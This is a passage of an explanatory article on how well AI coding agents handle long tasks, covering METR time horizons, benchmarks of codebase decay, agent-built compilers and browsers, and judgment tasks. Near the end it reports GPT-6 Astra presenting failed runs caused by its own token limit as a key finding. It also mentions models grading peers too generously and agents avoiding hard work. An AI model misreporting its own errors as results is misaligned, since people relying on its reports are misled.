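This model succeeds half the time on two-day jobs and 80% of the time on jobs that take a morning. By the same formula, tasks would have to be about five minutes long for it to succeed 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

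GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, meaning it would succeed on about 50% of tasks of that length. That rate is an average across tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

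### What a 16-hour horizon means

An agent's 16-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a human expert, and the agent's own running time can be shorter or longer. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and look up fewer things. But Cloos and colleagues' island agents ran for 30 hours without doing anything that would take an expert that long.

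The horizon doesn't measure memory either. A contractor might spend a day looking for a bug that an agent can find by reading three files. METR tries to choose tasks that form a single piece of work, and it would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. This tests memory within a session, but METR's tasks are self-contained, so an agent never needs to remember a decision from last week's conversation, such as the online shop's rule about cents.

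### From an hour to a working week

METR's estimates rose quickly during 2025. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in 2026 by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR.

| Model | METR's first estimate | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
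|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the January figures may not be exactly comparable with the one for Opus 4.6.

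The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

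*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, came out on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that need judgment, on which models did worse. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is best treated as rough because the earlier intervals were so wide.

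A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year. METR had found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year. The faster growth was already visible in January, when METR used new tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, though she doubted anyone could measure it. A working week is about 40 hours, so GPT-6 Astra reached the upper end of her January range but not her revised guess.

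### How solid are the numbers?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for models than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

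According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR's recordings show that its contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may explain the flat stretch, since time spent this way has little to do with how hard the task is. The flat stretch mostly affects how to interpret older gains, because GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already an hour. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

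The human times are a bigger source of error. METR treats each task's time as exact, although it comes from a few people's attempts or, for 29% of tasks, an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. Taking failed human attempts into account favored the models, raising their horizons by 28% to 47%.

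Witkin thinks the human times are far too long. METR recruited contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. On issues from METR's own code, its maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. If the same ratio held for the online shop, the programmer who built it might need only one to three hours for a job that METR would count as 16 hours. But the ratio comes from one organisation's code and may be very different elsewhere.

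If all the times were inflated equally, horizons would shrink but still double at the same rate. Witkin expects the inflation to be worse on long tasks, where expertise saves the most time, which would mean real progress has been slower than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler's check cannot rule this out, because it uses the same contractors' times. But the models all attempt the same tasks with the same scoring, so a model that solves more of them is better at this kind of work, however long the tasks take people. Witkin therefore goes too far in saying that no meaningful conclusions are possible.

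### Tidy tasks and real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are also tidier than most real work. The instructions have to be clear enough for a program to score the answer. The agent works alone, seldom has to work with limited resources and can usually recover from a mistake, and the files don't change unless it changes them. At a real company, a colleague may rewrite the payments code halfway through the job, and one careless command may delete customers' orders. METR rated the tasks in its original study for messiness, and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

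Those models date from early 2025, but AI companies' records of their own work suggest that a gap remains. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI published success rates for its agents, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running trained models.

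*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal results from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with the 26.7 hours extrapolated for the best models in September, which is 133 times as long. This implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

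The comparison has weaknesses. The longer horizons come from converting scores on an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks, into hours, and METR did not measure them. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a quarter of an office's tasks are impossible, or depend on information the agent can't get, no agent can complete 80% of the total, however short the tasks are. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections readers raised.

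OpenAI's two figures suggest that losing track of ideas over a long job is not the only reason its agents fail. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. With *b* at 0.6, as in the earlier example, the 80% horizon would be about 36 minutes, three times the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. If both figures describe similar work, success falls more gradually with task length than in the example, and agents fail many short tasks as well as long ones. These include tasks of 20 minutes, which are too short for losing track over a long job to be the cause.

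### A compiler and two browsers

Agents have also built programs that would take one person weeks or months, well beyond their measured horizons at the time. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game to a new platform. She notes that all these jobs had very precise specifications.

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write one for the programming language C. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. Their compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Carlini left most of the coding to the agents and focused on the harness and the tests.

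The compiler still depended on GCC, an established C compiler, for a step needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs. Its programs ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. By the end, new features and bug fixes often broke working features, and Carlini could not fully fix the remaining defects.

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tried a larger experiment in which hundreds of agents spent about a week building a web browser. Some agents planned the work and others carried it out, with little human steering, and the code grew to about 1.6 million lines. When Cursor released it, outsiders complained that they could not build a working program from it and that it relied on existing libraries for some of a browser's main functions. After some repairs, Willison got the browser running, and it displayed real web pages legibly, though with obvious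 glitches.

A programmer known as embedding-shapes, irritated by the publicity, then made a browser with one agent. Directing the agent took three days, and the browser came to about 20,000 lines of code. It used no outside code libraries except the operating system's own for drawing text and images, and it could also display ordinary web pages. Cursor's browser was 80 times as long. The two browsers have different features, so not all of the extra code was wasted, but line count is a poor guide to how large a job the agents finished.

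The agents had unusually good ways to check this work. C compilers have large public test suites, and the agents could compare their results with GCC's. Public standards describe how a browser should display a page. An agent building the online shop has no reference shop from which it could learn that refunds should be in cents. A finished demonstration also doesn't show whether anyone can maintain the code.

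### Can agents divide a long project?

The compiler and Cursor's browser were too big for any one context window, so the agents must have built them without any single agent holding the whole project in context. Cotra argues that this may be possible for most large software projects. She starts with short tasks, which are the hardest to divide among people. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it, and whoever takes that step needs the whole context.

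An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but its parts still affect each other. The rules of the game, for example, depend on how the graphics work. In a month-long job, one person can build a checkout while another builds the page for managing stock, and it may help to write a design document and split the work into tickets. Projects that take years of labour can nearly always be divided into smaller ones. Cotra suspects that most big software projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

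If Cotra is right, longer projects stop requiring longer memory at some point. Once agents can consistently do tasks of, say, 80 hours, manager agents could divide a project of any size among worker agents and use written records to pass on the necessary information. Agents are cheaper and much more patient than people, so they could keep far more thorough records than a human team would. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would leave out the work that people can divide among themselves.

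The word "consistently" is important to the argument because failures compound across the pieces of a project as they do across the steps of a session. If agents have a 50% chance of completing each of ten independent pieces, they will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. A manager agent can do better by testing each piece and sending back those that fail, but GPT-5's results suggest that an agent may fail some pieces every time. An 80-hour horizon at 50% success is therefore not enough to support the argument.

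Cotra herself thinks the plan probably won't fully work. Even on projects with careful records, it helps a lot when everyone understands the bigger picture, which tickets don't fully capture. She suggests it might take two months just to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that understanding to carry it out. The manager would then need a long horizon. Two months is about eight or nine times GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach that length in about 11 months, and only at a 50% success rate. Cotra still expects the approach to work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

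In the online shop, a manager agent might give the checkout to one worker, refunds to another and the monthly accounts to a third. The rule about cents applies to all three, so the manager should write it in every ticket. Then no worker has to remember how the rest of the shop was built. If the manager leaves the rule out, each worker may write code that passes its own tests, and the mistake appears only when the accounts add up the refunds. The manager has to recognise which details affect more than one piece, but it doesn't need to remember every detail of the shop.

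Both large demonstrations ran into this problem. Carlini's agents could easily share the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing. But building Linux was one huge job, so the agents all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this himself by having GCC compile most of the Linux files, so that different agents could find and fix bugs in different files.

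Cursor's engineers first let agents of equal rank choose their own tasks. The agents got in each other's way and avoided difficult work, so the engineers gave the planning to separate agents, which worked much better. Those planners divided up the browser project themselves, which supports Cotra's argument. But they had help from public web standards, which already separate page structure, styles and scripts. A planner working on a private company's software may have to infer the divisions from the code, along with rules that nobody wrote down.

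## What happens to a codebase that agents keep changing?

A project can become harder to change even though every change to it passes its tests. Suppose the online shop keeps its sales tax rate in a settings file, as the line "tax_rate = 5", and three sessions of a coding agent each need it:

1. The first session builds the checkout and adds a small function that reads the rate.
2. The second session builds refunds. The agent doesn't look for the existing function and writes its own, which assumes a rate of 5 if the line is missing.
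3. The third session builds the monthly accounts and adds a third way of reading the file.

All three work. Then the shop starts selling in a second state, where the rate is 8%, and the programmer asks for separate rates for each state. The agent replaces the old line with two new ones and updates the checkout and the accounts, but misses the refund code. That code can't find the old line, so it uses 5% without an error message. A customer in the new state who paid $100 plus $8 in tax gets back $105. The tests still pass because they only refund an order from the first state.

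If the agent has a 90% chance of finding each of the three pieces of code that read the file, it has a 73% chance of finding all three (0.9³). Alberto Fortin, the developer whose complaint Willison quoted, described this kind of duplication in a real project in 2025.

### Building on earlier changes

Most coding benchmarks can't detect this damage because the researchers discard the code after a single change. One response is to ask for a much larger change, as *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) does. It gives agents the release notes for the next version of a Python project and asks them to produce that version. The human developers had changed an average of about 610 lines in 21 files for each of the 48 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the smaller tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of the tasks in *SWE-EVO*.

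GPT-5.4 solved 25% of the 48 tasks. GLM-4.7 solved 39.6% in one harness and 4.2% in another, so the harness can matter more than the model. Xu and colleagues tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did better, solving about half the tasks without a special memory system. They left out two of the 48 tasks because the code already passed the target tests before the agent started.

These results show that large changes are hard, but they provide little evidence about decay, because each task starts from code that people wrote and the agent never has to build on its own earlier decisions.

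*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 stages, many of which depend on earlier ones. It compares how an agent performs when it starts each stage from a correct copy of the project with how it performs when it works through the stages in sequence, building on its own code.

Agents scored over 80% when they started from correct code, but when they started from their own code, the best score was Claude Opus 4.6's 38%. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The stages were the same in both cases, so the cause must be the agent's earlier work or the long session that produced it.

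The scoring exaggerates the damage somewhat. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision:

Recall = new tests passed / new tests required

Precision = (new tests passed + 1) / (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)

An average stage has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for existing behaviour. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 30 old ones (0.5%), its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/48, or 37.5%, and its score is 55%. One bug can easily break 30 tests, so a score of 38% doesn't mean that most of the program has stopped working.

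Agents added new features at a fairly steady rate throughout the sequence. Their scores levelled off because they broke existing features and didn't repair them, so the bugs remained in later stages. A language model that reviewed Opus 4.6's failures attributed about 57% of them to faulty logic rather than to missing parts or unnecessary edits.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. The agents kept their context from one stage to the next, compacting it when necessary. Midway through the sequence, they typically needed about 17% fewer steps than agents starting fresh at the same stage, apparently because they already knew the code. Still, compaction may have removed some important decisions, and a forgotten rule can lead to a bug that a reviewer calls faulty logic.

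Within the same harness, models that read and searched more of the code tended to score higher. The worst results came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests.

These models date from early 2026 or before. Xu and colleagues later reached 48.3% with their memory system.

### What the code looks like after many changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures the structure of the code as well as whether it works. It has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code, and later steps add support for other languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later.

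The agent never sees the tests. At each step it receives the new instructions and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its past decisions from the code.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, fully solved 14.8% of the steps. This standard is strict because a step counts only if the program also passes every test from earlier steps, so one early bug can make every later step fail. GPT-5.5 passed the core-feature tests on 66.8% of steps.

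Orlanski and colleagues defined "erosion" as the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They started from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. They then calculated:

Mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

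A program might have nine small functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4, and one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20. The small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 144 together, and the large one has a mass of 200. Erosion is 200/344, or 58%. If the next change adds 44 lines to the large function and raises its complexity to 25, its mass becomes 300 and erosion rises to 68%.

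Their other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It handled seven command-line options with seven identical pairs of branches, where one shared function would have been enough. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski describes this as a general habit of copying and pasting instead of refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

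Newer models have improved only slightly on the strict standard. The table combines November 2026 scores from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page with the average for 473 human-run Python projects that Orlanski and colleagues analysed.

| Code written by | Steps fully solved | Steps with core features working | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 70% | 43% |
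| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.4% | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 74.0% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 71.9% | 49% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 69.4% | 56% | 16% |
| Human-run projects | – | – | 34% | 19% |

GPT-6 Astra fully solved 32 steps, only three more than GPT-5.5. Its code was far less verbose than GPT-5.5's, and slightly less verbose than the human average, but more eroded. When Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned for longer, it wrote simpler code but cost about four times as much and solved no more steps. The list doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

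Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the human projects, but the comparison is rough. The agents built small programs from scratch in three to eight large steps, while many of the human projects were mature, and the "steps" in the human projects were randomly chosen points in their history. The list of wasteful patterns also draws on AI-written code, so it may miss patterns that are more common in human code.

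### Projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks leave out the people who normally review and repair an agent's work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, covers projects that include them. The researchers looked for public projects containing a configuration file for Cursor, the AI code editor, and used the file's date as the date of adoption. They compared how 806 such projects and 1,380 similar ones without the file changed over the same months.

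In the first month after adoption, the number of saved changes rose by 55%, and projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. After two months, the gain in speed had disappeared, but the effects on quality lasted. On average, complexity rose by 42%, and warnings from a program that checks code for likely problems rose by 30%. Duplication didn't change significantly.

Much of this came from writing more code. When He and colleagues controlled more closely for each project's size and speed, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects, so the amount of code doesn't fully explain the increase in complexity.

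More complex projects also grew more slowly afterwards. By the study's estimates, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added later by roughly a fifth. Complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel Cursor's benefit, so it can't explain the whole slowdown. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less. Projects still gained speed in months when someone edited the Cursor configuration, which fits that explanation.

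This study is the best evidence here about real projects, but most of its projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, before the models that Karpathy and Willison credit with a large improvement. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. The configuration file shows only that someone set Cursor up, and the comparison projects may have used other AI tools.

He and colleagues also cite a study in which projects accepted 83.8% of 567 changes written with Claude Code. A codebase can still grow more complex at that acceptance rate, because a reviewer can reasonably approve each of the three ways of reading the shop's tax rate without noticing the other two.

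### Lost memory or no reason to tidy up?

People let code decay too. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects that Orlanski and colleagues studied, and engineers often postpone clean-ups to meet deadlines. Agents can cause the same decay sooner because they write faster. In Carlini's C compiler, for example, new features often broke old ones after only two weeks, though this is only an anecdote.

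The agent's speed can't explain all of the decay, since SlopCodeBench measures decay per step rather than per day. That leaves two main explanations for the duplicated code in the shop. The agent may have failed to recall or find the existing function for reading the tax rate. Or it may have had that information and written a duplicate anyway, because its instructions and training reward working code more than simple code.

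Some of the duplication is hard to explain as a failure of memory. Claude Opus 4.7 put its seven pairs of branches in a single function, so it could probably see the earlier ones when it added the later ones.

Instructions also make a large difference. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of wasteful habits, erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average. The agent had no more memory than before, so it must already have been able to write simpler code. But the share of steps it fully solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, such instructions made the code simpler at the start but did not slow its decay. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the steps.

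Repeated feedback may work better than a single instruction. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), researchers sent agents messages about functions that were too complex or not fully tested, then manually examined the 20 largest reductions from two model families. In 17 of them, the agent had divided the code into named parts that could be tested separately, as a good engineer would. These were the most successful cases, so they don't show how agents usually respond.

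Training may also encourage needless code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites evidence that training on human preferences rewards longer answers and that one common form of reinforcement learning makes answers longer, especially wrong ones. Neither finding comes from research on code quality, so the link to needless code is plausible but unproven.

Memory still matters, because the same model scored much higher on SWE-Milestone with the memory system built by Xu and colleagues than without it. But that score measures whether features work. An agent with better memory might break fewer features and still leave the code more complicated than necessary.

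To separate the two explanations, researchers could give agents the same sequence of changes under four conditions. Half the agents would get an accurate list of the project's existing functions. Within each half, some agents would get feedback on complexity and the others only on whether the code works. The list alone should prevent most of the duplication if lost memory is the main problem. If incentives are the main problem, agents with the list will keep adding duplicates unless they also get feedback on complexity.

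A programmer can try a simpler version in the shop by asking the agent to list every place that reads the settings file before asking for separate tax rates. If the agent misses the refund code, the problem is memory or search. If it lists all three places but then leaves them separate, it lacks an instruction, or some other incentive, to remove the duplication.

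## Is a failing agent really like a drunk expert?

Agents sometimes duplicate code that they can see but have no reason to reuse. "Drunk" is an odd word for that, though it does fit some other failures. Psychologists have studied how alcohol affects thinking, so we can take the comparison literally and check it against their findings.

### What alcohol does to thinking

The best-known account of drunken behavior is alcohol myopia, which the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed in 1990. They argued that alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most noticeable and immediate, leaving too little capacity for anything more distant. An insulted drinker, for example, reacts to the insult and hardly thinks about the next morning. The theory also predicts that a drunk person may be more careful than a sober one if the most noticeable thing in the room is a warning.

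Alcohol also reduces working memory. *The Effect of Alcohol and Sexual Arousal*, a study of people's intentions to use condoms, compared alcohol with placebo drinks and found that working memory was lower at higher levels of intoxication and that sexual arousal lowered it too.

A smaller working memory can sometimes help. In *Uncorking the muse*, Jarosz, Colflesh and Wiley (2012) gave volunteers enough alcohol to reach a blood level of about .075, just under the usual American limit for driving, then gave them word puzzles. Each puzzle has three words, and the solver looks for a fourth that makes a phrase with each of them. For PEACH, ARM and TAR, an example in Chicago magazine, the answer is PIT. The drinkers solved more puzzles, took less time, and more often felt the answer had come as a sudden insight.

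The researchers explain this by attention. A solver who concentrates hard on peaches as fruit may keep coming up with "tree" and "pie", while a less focused solver may also think of "pit". Wiley, quoted by the British Psychological Society (BPS), said that being too focused "can blind you to novel possibilities". *Creativity and working memory capacity in sports* gives the same explanation of the alcohol research. Its own study found that working memory did not limit creative decisions among skilled players, which hints that experts may depend on working memory less than beginners do.

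The research on alcohol and creativity is thin and inconsistent, though. People can become more creative just because they believe they have been drinking, so a study needs a placebo group to separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of that belief. Word puzzles also take only seconds, so they are little evidence of whether a drunk engineer could write payment software, which requires keeping several constraints in mind for hours.

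### Where the comparison fits

Agents often favour immediate cues over earlier instructions. When the programmer asks for refunds in the tenth hour, the request is at the end of the context window and the rule about cents is hours back, if it is still there at all. In experiments by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini followed comments in the code it was editing and broke an instruction that had stayed in its context throughout. Alcohol myopia would predict something similar.

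Myopia would not predict everything in those experiments. The comments prevailed mostly when they favored security or privacy, so their content mattered as well as their position. Models can also rely on old information. When a user revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an outdated one, whereas a myopic reader should have picked the latest.

The uneven loss of ability fits the comparison better. A drunk person can usually still recite a phone number but struggles to follow two conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly good at finding one ordered run in a long list of strings but poor at finding the longest, though this was partly because its output was limited. An agent also keeps its general knowledge of programming through a long session.

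No evidence from long sessions shows agents gaining insight as the drinkers did. Cloos and colleagues' island agents, which had no task, tended to idle, and a programmer has no reason to expect an agent to become more inventive by its tenth hour.

### Waiting does not sober an agent up

A drunk expert sobers up with time, so a supervisor can send them home and get better work in the morning. An agent that sits idle overnight resumes with the same weights and context. To change its limits, someone has to start a new session, change the harness or switch to another model.

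Luu gives an example of how much the harness can matter. Dennis Snell, a programmer, told him he had spent a day going through security reports that Anthropic had produced with its Mythos model and sent to his employer. Some described real vulnerabilities, but many were worthless. At the time, Luu was using a model he believes was moderately weaker, yet it gave him a steady stream of bugs with no known false positives, because he had built a process for rejecting the false ones. He concludes that a reasonable set-up matters at least as much as the latest model. This is one person's experience, and his checks may have missed some false positives, but a tired or drunk expert would not improve in this way just because their office changed.

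Switching models can also help. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning those whose success is easy to check. METR based this judgment mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. A programmer whose agent keeps failing at verifiable tasks may therefore find that an upgrade solves the problem.

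The right change depends on the cause. A new session clears out old mistakes and clutter. A better harness can bring the right file back into the context window or catch an error before it spreads. A weakness in the weights is present from the start of a session and needs a different model or more training. The word "drunk" wrongly suggests that the agent is really a better engineer who will recover with time.

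### Copies and repeated tries

Unlike a drunk engineer, a model can be copied, so a company can give several copies the same question, each with a fresh context. Luu has independent agents repeatedly check whether a suspected bug is real, which substantially reduces false reports but uses more tokens.

Copies can also help with inconsistency. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so two identical requests can produce different code. Kelly and colleagues measured this kind of unreliability in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), using 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

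Such a drop can happen even if the model doesn't get worse from one try to the next. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five answers in a row right 86% of the time (0.97⁵). These figures don't apply to programming, because the questions are not about coding and most of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception. The researchers also built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. But Luu's experiments with code also produced results that varied widely from run to run.

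Trying several times and comparing the answers reduces scattered errors. Suppose a model judges correctly 80% of the time whether a function handles cents properly. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three copies is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 94%. Voting doesn't work for whole programs because no two will be identical, so the programmer needs tests to pick the best one.

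However, the copies' errors are not fully independent, because the copies share weights and therefore many blind spots. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and more copies would probably have failed them too. This may be why Luu got better results by varying the agents. For the same money or time, agents with different "personas" caught more false reports than agents that all answered the same question in the same way, and adding contrarian agents helped further.

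Coding agents and drunk people are both inconsistent, so the comparison is partly right. But it is misleading about timing, because it implies that an agent works well at first and then gets worse. A fresh agent can be wrong on its first try and right on its second, so a programmer has no good reason to trust the first hour's work just because the session is new.

### Judgment without quick feedback

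Some failures would remain even if every copy had a perfect memory. METR's tests of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, produced the longer time horizons for models such as GPT-6 Astra and also included work that calls for judgment. *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes these tests in some detail. In programming and optimisation, METR often could not find experts who could beat the best models. The models' advantage shrank quickly when they had to choose a promising line of research, assess someone else's work, or make a decision that nobody could check immediately.

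In one task, agents had to design new tests of AI ability to help METR's research. METR's staff found none of the tests informative enough to use in their report. The agents kept designing familiar tests with automatic scoring, even when the instructions specifically asked for another kind.

This looks like a habit from training, which favours work that a program can score. The merit of a research idea may take months to show and may never reduce to a single number. For the online shop, an agent can check within seconds whether the refund code runs, but nobody will know until after a season of sales, if then, whether the shop should have built gift cards instead.

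The models are also improving at this work. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR used none of the designs, but this doesn't contradict the rating, since researchers may learn nothing they want to know from a competent test. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR's own staff were also the judges, so the result depends partly on what one organisation finds useful.

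Another experiment tested how well models grade test designs. A model's marks agreed fairly well with those of METR's researchers when the designs came from a weaker model, but were too generous when they came from a model of similar or greater ability. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 rated some of GPT-6 Astra's tasks an average of 0.2 higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Adding more copies won't fix this, because averaging their marks reduces random error but not a bias they all share. If each of ten copies tends to mark a piece of work worth 0.5 as 0.7, their average will also be about 0.7. The bias probably arises because a model misses the same flaws in another's work that it would miss in its own, though the experiment does not prove this. A stronger model's marks should be more reliable, but there is no stronger model to mark the strongest one's work.

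METR also had models assess critiques of philosophical arguments. The best models scored above the estimated consistency of experts who had five minutes for each critique, but no public model matched experts who had fifteen minutes. Each assessment is short, so the length of the session can't explain that gap, and on this test a hurried expert is a better comparison than a drunk one.

METR had seen a similar pattern earlier in the year with models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an opponent's moves. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

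When an agent fails because of poor judgment, it helps to turn part of the question into something a program can test, to compare a model's marks with human marks before relying on them, and to train models on problems with slower or vaguer feedback. Longer memory would do little. The agent may have no good judgment to recover on these tasks, although the comparison with a drunk expert suggests that its judgment is intact and it only needs to sober up.

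### Ordinary work at Epoch

Real jobs mix checkable work with judgment, and Epoch AI has tried to measure how well models handle both. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round of tests in October with six models and 11 tasks from Epoch's daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its own staff.

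*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. However, a manager would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back. Meeting 65% of the requirements also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, because the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

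In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It limited their output to too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This kind of error can distort a result. For example, a model that would answer 80% of the questions correctly with enough tokens would score about 62% if a random 22% of its runs ended without an answer.

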